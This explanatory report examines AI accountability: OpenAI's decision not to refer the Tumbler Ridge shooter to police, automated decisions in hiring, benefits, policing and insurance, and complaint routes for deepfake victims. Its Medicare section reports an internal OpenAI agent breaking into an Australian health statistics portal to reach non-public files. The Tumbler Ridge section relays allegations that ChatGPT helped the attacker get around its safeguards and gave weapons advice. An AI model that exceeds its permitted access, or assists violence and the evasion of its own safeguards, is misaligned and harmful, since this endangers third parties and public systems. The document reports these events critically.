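OpenAI's version of events comes mainly from a letter that its vice-president of global policy sent to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required, so OpenAI closed the account without referring it.

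Reports of what the reviewers read are less certain. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources, who said that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police.

Later reports contained more serious allegations about the chatbot's answers. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes an American journalist's report that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described another media report, which alleged that the chatbot had given her advice on weapons accessories and engaged in violent fantasies in the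 months before the attack. These are journalists' allegations, not findings by a court or regulator.

They also do not establish what OpenAI knew when it decided not to refer Van Rootselaar to the police. O'Leary says she had a second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public. The reviewers who decided in June 2025 could not have read anything she wrote later. If she continued on the second account after the ban, OpenAI's failure to recognise a banned user may have mattered as much as its threshold for calling the police.

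Outsiders have struggled to check OpenAI's account. paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company in February for information about its interactions with the attacker. The commissioner's office says OpenAI did not comply, so it opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI then asked a court to review the order.

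Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. But police officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, which OpenAI probably did not know. An officer who knew about those visits might have taken the flagged messages more seriously than a reviewer who had only the messages.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months before O'Leary's letter of 26 February. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. The criteria also cover a user who poses an imminent risk without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account under the new rules.

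A new threshold does not help with cases reviewers have already closed unless someone reopens them. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon asked OpenAI in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

OpenAI also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of its automated thresholds. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to DW.

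It is harder to tell how much has changed in practice. Solomon initially replied that he had not seen a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols, meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reports. British Columbia is suing OpenAI, as are several victims' families. The province alleges that the company never delivered the reforms it promised (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

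### Whether developers should have a duty to warn

OpenAI set its own threshold for calling the police, whereas California law requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. The state's Supreme Court established that duty in 1976, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A patient at a university clinic had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her.

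The court held that when a therapist knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, this could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

Tarasoff was not the psychologist's patient, much as a non-user is not an AI company's customer. This similarity is the main argument for extending the duty to AI companies. A company's reviewers may be the only people who know about a threat, and the person in danger has no way to find out from them. OpenAI already employs people to assess such threats, so a duty to report the ones they have confirmed would not require new surveillance. That partly answers the objection of Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer quoted by Grenada Chronicle, who opposes forcing companies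 to build systems that screen people's chats.

TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* sets out several objections. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, says that under current law a chatbot does not have the "special relationship" with its user that a therapist has with a patient. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University says therapists have licences and training in assessing threats, while AI companies lack this expertise and accountability. She also warns that monitoring tools could flag members of minority groups disproportionately. People who fear a police report may also stop using chatbots to talk about their distress.

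That fear could also deter people from seeing a therapist, so it is not a decisive reason to treat AI companies differently. Scale is a more serious difference. A therapist knows a limited number of patients, often over many months, while a company must pick out a few dangerous strangers among hundreds of millions of users. If courts held the company liable for missed attacks but never for needless reports, it would have a strong reason to report too many people. Limiting the duty to what reviewers have read would reduce this problem, but it could encourage companies to review less.

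US law already takes this narrower approach to child sexual abuse material. Online services must report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they become aware of it, but the reporting law does not require them to search for it. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, though that figure does not measure how many children were protected. An illegal image is usually easier to recognise than an intention to kill, but staff who find one also know that they must report it and where. OpenAI's headline figures include no comparable count of users it referred to the police over violence, so it is difficult for outsiders to judge its new threshold.

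### The Medicare portal

A developer can also be slow to tell an outsider even when it has no user's privacy to protect. On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was researching medical spending and lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency before it gained access to non-public files on the Medicare site.

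By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach during a review of past agent activity. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it.

OpenAI did not tell agencies about the breach for the first eight weeks because it had not noticed it in the agent's records. The government's own systems had missed it too. The remaining four weeks of delay were largely OpenAI's choice. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to give agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

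One reason to wait is that an early report may be wrong or leave out what the recipient needs. But other people might also have found the weakness that let the agent in. When Services Australia investigated in September, it confirmed that a vulnerability existed, so the weakness had probably remained open while OpenAI wrote its report. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the press it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

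The email then went to an inbox for public tips, which agency staff checked once a day. They first saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach a week later. OpenAI's knowledge could protect the agency only if someone had a duty to pass it on promptly and a way to reach the people who could act on it. A deadline could have shortened the delay by up to four weeks, and a direct contact by several more days.

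## Automated decisions about applicants, claimants and suspects

An organisation that refuses someone a job, a flat or a benefit usually tells them, but it rarely explains how it reached the decision or whether software was involved. The person may therefore not know when there is an error to report.

### From an application to a letter

Suppose a woman applies for a job at a company that uses screening software. She uploads her CV and fills in a questionnaire. The software turns these into data, such as years of experience and gaps between jobs, and a model combines the data into a score of 62 out of 100. The employer has set a threshold of 70. A recruiter looks through the candidates above the threshold and rejects everyone else with one click. The applicant gets an email saying the company has chosen other people.

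A decision to reject a job applicant can go wrong well before the recruiter clicks the button. The software may have counted a year of caring for a parent as unemployment, or the model may have learned to prefer people who resemble the employer's past hires. The cutoff score may reflect how many interviews the recruiter has time for. The applicant can't tell from the rejection email whether any of these things affected the decision.

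Vendors sell this software to employers, landlords screening tenants, insurers reviewing treatment requests and agencies checking benefit claims. These customers want to spend less time on each case and avoid bad hires, unpaid rent or improper payments. A strict threshold can help them do all of this, but it harms the people they wrongly reject. People rarely sue over a score they don't know about, though job applicants have sued the software company Workday, and tenants have obtained a settlement from SafeRent, which scores them for landlords.

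A vendor's mistake can also cause several employers to reject the same applicant. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studies recommendations by pymetrics, a vendor whose assessments influence hiring at many companies. One of its concerns is systemic rejection, where every employer a person applies to turns them down. It also argues that auditors should examine each position separately. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the totals for men and women could still look equal.

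### Outcomes nobody observes

An employer can check how well the people it hired do their jobs, but it never sees how well the people it rejected would have done. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it is meant to improve.

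In an invented example, 10,000 people apply to a large employer. The software passes 2,000 of them, the employer hires them all, and 1,400 turn out to be good at the job. The employer calculates

success rate = good hires / all hires = 1,400 / 2,000 = 70%

The rejected applicants would want to know a different figure:

share of qualified people hired = good hires / (good hires + qualified people rejected)

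If 100 of the 8,000 rejected applicants were qualified, the software found 1,400 of 1,500 qualified people, or 93%. If 1,600 were qualified, it found 1,400 of 3,000, or 47%. The employer sees a success rate of 70% in both cases.

The employer can even become more satisfied as more qualified people are rejected. Suppose it needs only 1,000 workers, so it raises the threshold, and 800 of the people it hires are good at the job. The success rate rises to 80%, but the software has rejected another 600 people who would have done well.

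The employer could find out by giving a random 200 of the 8,000 rejected applicants a proper interview or a trial. It would expect to find two or three qualified people in the first case and 40 in the second. If the employer can already fill its posts with good workers, it has little commercial reason to pay for the test.

A cheaper option is to train a second model to predict the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses this approach and calls it naive to measure fairness only among the people accepted. The predictions still depend on assumptions about people whose outcomes nobody has seen. The same paper points out that comparing how often the software accepts each group avoids this problem, because it does not require knowing how well the rejected people would have done. Anyone with the records can make this comparison. A large difference between groups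 is a reason to investigate, though it does not show which individuals the employer should have hired.

### Three benefit systems

Errors in public benefits are better documented than errors in hiring, because governments have sometimes had to reopen the cases. In three well-known examples, agencies used automation to look for fraud or overpayment and demanded money from many people who owed nothing. Two of the systems applied fixed rules, and the third, a Dutch system, included machine learning.

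Michigan's MiDAS system used programmed rules to check unemployment claims. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and the state's unemployment agency has acknowledged that it falsely accused about 20,000 people of fraud in that time. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of the cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of them.

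The agency's finances gave no sign of a problem, since MiDAS would have seemed a success if judged by the money it brought in. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a contingency fund made up mostly of fines for fraud grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, and legislators voted to use some of it to balance the state budget. The fund had begun growing before MiDAS, so the system did not cause all of the increase.

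The agency began requiring staff to check fraud findings shortly before the state's auditor general published a critical report. Congressman Sander Levin then pressed for a review of every automated case. According to the University of Michigan (2024), the wait for a compensation settlement was nearly nine years.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, the government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, even those when she earned nothing, so she appears to have been overpaid benefits. If a person could not explain the difference, the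 government treated the apparent overpayment as a debt.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). A tribunal had repeatedly rejected the scheme's method of income averaging in individual appeals, and the government had received legal advice that the method was unlawful. The scheme continued anyway, so people who won their appeals corrected only their own debts.

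The judge credited a class action that began in November 2019 with ending the scheme's financial consequences. BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme* reports that a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, later found evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. This evidence led the claimants' lawyers to reopen an earlier settlement, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation.

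The Dutch tax authority used two tools to check claims for childcare benefit. Researchers at the University of Antwerp describe the first as extremely accurate at finding mistakes, but the law at the time allowed no mistakes. Parents had to repay an average of €27,500 to €30,000, in full and at once. A more accurate tool would not have helped these families, because the harm came from the penalty.

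Officials used the second tool, a machine-learning model, to choose whom to investigate. It scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* reports, from an investigation by two Dutch newsrooms, that the model was in use from April 2013 to July 2020 and gave high scores to people with low incomes, while those with high incomes were not inspected. Selective labels make such a pattern hard to correct, since officials find few errors among people they do not inspect.

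Parents, their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed the affair, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. The number of victims is still unsettled. NL Times' *Over 68,000 people come forward as victims of benefits scandal* reports 68,376 applicants, and DutchNews' *Over 33,000 families acknowledged as benefit scandal victims* (2024) reports that the authorities had recognised fewer than half of them as victims by January 2024. Both figures cover the whole affair, and nobody has established how many of these people the machine-learning model selected.

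### A match treated as an identification

Facial recognition software compares a photo of an unknown person with a large collection of photos and returns the closest faces. The closest face may belong to someone who merely looks similar, so developers and many police forces say a match is only a lead.

In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she alleges in her lawsuit that a Fargo detective obtained the warrant based only on a facial recognition match from Clearview AI. She spent almost six months in jail and lost her home, her car and her belongings.

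Police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report. If that is right, only one of the two forces treated the match as an identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges in December 2025, and the city acknowledged investigative errors the following March. The police deny wrongdoing in the lawsuit, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells facial recognition.

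In a similar arrest, Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed his lawsuit against the detective to proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge did not rule on whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

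Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, knows of at least 16 wrongful arrests in which police relied on a face match. The true number is probably higher. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says officers sometimes avoid recording their use of AI, so a suspect may never learn why police arrested him. The developer may not learn of the mistake either, because an arrest looks like a successful search until someone proves the suspect innocent.

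### Denied care and the few who appeal

In health insurance, unlike in hiring, the person refused is usually a customer of the deployer. She or her employer chose the insurer, but she did not choose the software it uses to review her doctor's request. In a survey of 93 US insurers, 84% said they used AI or machine learning for some purpose. The survey is cited in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, by the health policy research organisation KFF. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* says that many insurers do not document how accurate their models are.

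The best figures concern prior authorisation, in which a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans for people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. These plans refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals appealed.

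The pattern was stronger for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. It reports that the insurers refused 12% of requests, patients appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that patients appealed.

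Of every 100 refusals, patients appealed 18 and won about 17, a success rate of 95%. That rate cannot be applied to all refusals, because patients probably appeal when they have a strong case. The share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if every refusal that was not appealed was right, to 99%, if every one of those was wrong. The appeals cannot narrow this range because they give results only for the refusals that were appealed, just as an employer sees the performance only of the people it hired. A reversal may also mean that the doctor supplied a missing document, in which case the first decision was reasonable on the information available.

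None of these figures shows how many refusals came from AI. The inspector general found that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, refused 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% when insurers decided for themselves, and that insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. The report does not attribute these results to software. Families suing UnitedHealth say it used naviHealth's algorithm to cut off care, but the company told reporters that the algorithm was not used to make coverage decisions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth’s $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors*.

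Appeals are even rarer in the plans people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports about 85 million refused in-network claims and some 263,000 appeals, or about three per thousand. Insurers upheld two-thirds of the refusals that people appealed. These were claims for payment after treatment, and insurers refused many for administrative reasons, so the figures are not directly comparable with Medicare's. Lack of information probably discourages some appeals. In a 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

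### What a person needs in order to object

A person can challenge a decision only if she knows about it, and if she isn't told the reasons, she has to guess what to disprove. Auditors in Michigan found that the state unemployment agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). A claimant who knows that the agency thinks she worked in March, for example, can send it a payslip.

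She may also need to see the data behind the decision, since the system can calculate correctly but use another person's debts. She then needs someone who has the authority to change the result, and a way to appeal if they refuse.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

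The word "solely" could let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve every score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. A rejected loan applicant can therefore have rights against the company that scored her, even though she was never its customer.

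An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could help. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

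These rights help people find errors in their own cases. They are less useful against selective labels, because an accurate explanation of one applicant's rejection does not show how many other qualified people the employer rejected.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, who must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, even when the decision is not fully automated. However, the EU has postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to December 2027, including the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using such a system to make or assist decisions about them. People who do not know that a system is being used have little reason to ask for an explanation.

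### Whether human review corrects errors

Michigan's unemployment fraud cases allow a rough comparison between automated decisions and those involving staff. Besides the fully automated cases, the agency had about 28,000 fraud findings in which staff had some involvement. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that it had reversed about 47.5% of those it had re-examined that year. The error rate for automated decisions was 93%, which suggests that staff caught many mistakes but that nearly half of the accusations they approved were still wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the agency did not assign cases at random, and staff may have handled different kinds of claim.

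If the same rate held for all 28,000, about 13,000 more people were wrongly accused. Adding the 20,000 from the automated period gives about 33,000, close to the total of more than 34,000 reported in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018).

Reviewers may approve errors because they have too little time to read each case. The recruiter in the invented example would need 133 hours to spend one minute on each of the 8,000 rejected applicants. A lawsuit against Cigna, another US insurer, alleges that its system let doctors refuse claims in batches at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

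An employer can also discourage its reviewers from disagreeing with the software. The same newsletter, which campaigns against insurers' practices, reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. It also reports that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the report is accurate, an employee who often sided with the patient's doctor would have risked her job.

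Reviewers do better when they have information that the software lacked and a reason to use it. The Fargo detective could have checked where Lipps was at the time of the thefts. Insurers that run Medicare's private plans have an added incentive to review refusals carefully, because any refusal they uphold on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Marketplace plans and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, have no such automatic step.

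KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare's private plans, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplace. The inspector general's office has suggested that Medicare's automatic independent review may help explain the difference, since insurers expect someone else to check their work. The plans also cover different patients and treatments, so the difference does not prove that review is the cause. The independent reviewer sees a case only after the patient or her doctor has made the first appeal.

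## Complaint routes for people without an account

A woman who finds a fake sexual image of herself, a clone of her voice or a false statement about her may know only where she came across it, so her complaint tends to go to whoever published or carried it. The developer of the AI system that made the material may never hear about the complaint. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment at least knows which company to appeal to.

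### Where each report ends up

A person who finds a fake sexual image of herself on a website should save the page's address and a screenshot, then ask the site to remove the picture. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, says that only platforms can take such images down. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that she can report the platform to the agency if it has not acted within 48 hours. World Journal's *私密影像遭擅自上網 FTC設申訴管道協助下架* reports that the complaint form asks for the platform's name and where the image appeared, and that she can decide how much to say about herself. She can also report the person who posted the picture to the police.

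She may struggle to find the right form. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* cites a review by Rachel Keels, a Cornell Tech student, which found that advertisements for paid services can push official forms down the search results. Some paid services may not help her. The FTC (2026) announced in October that a court had temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images). Money Talks News' *Young Men Were Sextorted* reports that the agency accuses the company of charging $1,499 to $20,000 for services it often did not deliver. The company has defended its sales tactics in the past and said it would oppose the order.

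If a fraudster clones a woman's voice to deceive her relative, the most urgent call is to the relative's bank, which may still be able to stop the payment. She can then report the fraud to the police, and after that to the voice-cloning company if she can identify it and has a recording to send.

A chatbot's false statement is easier to trace, because whoever saw it knows which product wrote it. The person it describes can send the developer a screenshot or, in the EU, complain to a data protection authority, as noyb did for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. But if somebody else saw the statement, she depends on that person to tell her and keep a copy. If Doe's allegations against OpenAI are true, even reaching the right company does not guarantee a correction.

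### Filing without an account

Indicator reviewed the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 May and 19 May 2026, the date of a US legal deadline for removal forms. It found some way to report a fake sexual image on all but one, Apple's App Store. For five of the 16, including Bluesky, Roblox and Twitch, it could not find a form that worked without logging in. Two of these five said they would offer one from 19 May.

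Some of the companies in the review also build image generators. Google Search has a reporting option for content that falsely shows a person in a sexual act or an intimate state. X lets people report a post under the new US law after they choose a category for private or non-consensual content. Instagram's app had a small note at the bottom of its reporting screen that led to a form elsewhere. All of these forms cover material that someone has posted or that appears in search results. A report made through one of them may not reach the company's AI developers, even if their product made the image.

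A form also reveals little about how a platform handles complaints. Indicator notes that X failed to remove the deepfake nudes that researchers flagged in a 2024 test of its reporting system. The FTC now tells platforms to give people without an account an easy way to file, assign each request a number, and explain whether they removed the image and, if not, why. The number helps the person who complained, the platform and the police confirm that they are discussing the same image. But the law does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or reject, so outsiders can't easily compare platforms.

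### The Take It Down Act

The law behind these forms is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It allows the person in an intimate image, or someone she authorises, to ask a platform to remove it if it was published without her consent. She doesn't need an account. Her written notice must contain

- her signature, or that of her representative
- enough information for the platform to find the image
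- a short statement that she believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual, with any relevant information
- contact details

The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about. The FTC has enforced these duties since 19 May 2026, and its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

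According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the duties apply broadly to services that provide a forum for user-generated content. The FTC says they also cover services that regularly publish or host intimate images shared without consent. An image editor that returns a picture privately to one user does not obviously fit either description.

The notice doesn't identify the tool used to make the picture, and the platform has no duty to find out. The platform can comply fully by deleting the post, which matters a great deal to the woman in the picture because fewer people will see it. But the developer learns nothing from the deletion, and the man who made the picture can go back to the same generator and make another.

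The FTC has also written to 12 companies that sell nudification tools, but its complaint was that they appeared to give victims no way to request the removal of images on their platforms. The FTC says its letter is not a formal finding that the company broke the law. A company could perhaps address this complaint by adding a removal form while still offering tools that undress people in photos.

By June 2026 the clearest results had come from criminal law. The Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to publish such an image of an adult without her consent if the publisher intends or causes harm. Threatening to publish one is also a crime, but making one and keeping it is not an offence under the Act. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, from NCOSE, a campaign group that supported the law, reports that a 37-year-old man became the first person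 convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty in April. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. A victim who saw only the finished picture could not have known which of them to complain about, but investigators with access to the phone might have been able to work it out.

The authorities have also seized websites. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) describes one such operation. A seizure stops a site from showing the pictures at that address, but again leaves the generator unchanged.

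### Matching fingerprints

If the same picture appears on many sites, the person shown in it would have to send each site a notice. Hash matching reduces this work. A hash is a short string of numbers that software calculates from a picture as its fingerprint. StopNCII offers hash matching free to adults, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a free equivalent for minors called Take It Down.

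The woman selects the picture on her phone or computer. Software on the device calculates the fingerprint and sends only that to the service, so the picture never leaves her device. The service shares the fingerprint with participating platforms, which calculate fingerprints of the pictures people upload and compare them with the list. If one matches, the platform can block or review the upload.

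Some hashes change completely if a single pixel changes, so they find only exact copies. A perceptual hash instead summarises the visual pattern, and similar pictures get similar fingerprints. If each fingerprint is a string of ones and zeros, then

distance = number of positions at which the two fingerprints differ

and the platform treats two pictures as the same if the distance is below a chosen threshold. Suppose that a fingerprint has 256 positions and the threshold is 30. A copy that someone has saved at lower quality might differ in five positions and would match. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128.

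A newly generated picture can escape detection because it is a different picture. If the man uploads the same holiday photo and asks for another pose and background, the new picture's fingerprint might differ from the old one in 90 positions. Raising the threshold above 90 would catch it but would also block many innocent pictures. The Act requires a platform to search only for known identical copies, not for new variants.

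Matching also requires her to have the picture. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) notes that it is hard to find out whether a deepfake exists without uploading a photo to an outside search tool.

A developer could use a fingerprint of the original holiday photo to stop variants from being generated, which a fingerprint of one finished picture cannot do. If the woman pictured submitted one, an image generator could refuse to undress anyone in a matching upload, whatever pose the user requested. This would protect only the photos she thought to submit, and a nudification service would have no commercial reason to take part.

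### False and abusive notices

Critics worry that people will use the Act to remove lawful material. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual images do serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and legal protection for mistaken removals all encourage platforms to delete material before checking it. She is especially concerned about trans people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech.

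A platform has a financial reason to behave as she predicts:

expected penalty for ignoring a notice = chance that it is valid × chance that the FTC penalises the failure × $53,088

Suppose a notice has only a 1% chance of being valid, and the FTC would penalise one in 100 failures to remove a post after a valid notice. The expected penalty for leaving the post up is still about $5.30, probably more than the platform earns from an ordinary post. If the platform removes the post in good faith because the facts make unlawful publication apparent, the Act protects it from claims even if the image turns out to be lawful. The Act gives the person who posted it no procedure for objecting.

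Pfefferkorn also expects enforcement to be politically uneven, with few consequences for companies close to the US administration. A platform that expects no penalty has little reason to remove content quickly. Removing too much and acting too slowly are therefore both likely, and the frequency of each will probably differ between platforms.

Platforms could demand proof of identity to make false notices harder, but a victim may not want to send a photo of her passport to a site that has already published a sexual image of her. In an extreme case that RadarOnline's *FBI Moves to Seize 'Nude Leaks' Sites* (2026) reports from court documents, a site allegedly required identification for removals and then sold apparently removed images with copies of victims' documents. RadarOnline is a tabloid and these are allegations, but they show why it has advantages to require only a signature and a statement,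 as the Act does.

Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US law* proposes that companies be more open about how they respond to complaints and use the data to make fewer mistakes. An appeal process would also help. A platform could hide a picture within 48 hours, ask the person who posted it for evidence of consent, and restore it if the notice proved false. Publishing how many pictures were removed or restored, and how many requests were refused, would give outsiders some evidence of whether the critics are right.

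### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 85 of the *EU AI Act*, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the public body that checks whether products follow the rules. The complaint can be about the AI tool itself, and the complainant need not be a user. Authorities must take complaints into account in their work, but the article doesn't guarantee complainants an investigation or a decision in their own case.

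When the EU's ban on nudification systems took effect in December 2026, the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* directed people to national authorities and to a complaint tool run by the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, confirms that affected individuals can use the tool without any professional connection to the company concerned. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the tool covers two main groups of AI systems, with some exceptions: those built by the same company or corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model, and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

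A complaint about Grok's image editor should go to the AI Office, because xAI built both the model and the product. If an independent company built a nudification app on another developer's open-weight model, the complaint would normally go to a national authority. A victim who doesn't know which tool made the picture of her can't tell where to complain. She also can't use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* to report that the underlying model's developer neglected its own duties, such as assessing systemic risks, because the channel accepts such complaints only from companies that build products on these models.

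The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* requires complainants to give their name and contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the alleged breach. They receive a reference number, and the office tells them if the complaint falls outside its remit. The tool does not accept complaints about other laws, so Holmen's data protection complaint would have to go elsewhere. A victim of voice-clone fraud would need to show how someone broke the AI Act, not just that the fraud happened.

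### What a developer needs from a complaint

To correct a fault, a developer has to find it, reproduce it and check that the correction works. A complaint is much more useful if it names the tool and the version. A developer that tests only its current model may find nothing wrong and dismiss a complaint about an older one that other companies still use. If the person complaining doesn't know the version, the date helps.

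The developer also needs the output, preferably the original file or recording, because a screenshot can lose hidden information about where a picture came from. For a false statement, it needs the question and the answer, and should know whether the chatbot searched the web. Few victims will have all of this. The platform that hosts a picture may know more, since it holds the uploaded file and can see the account's other posts.

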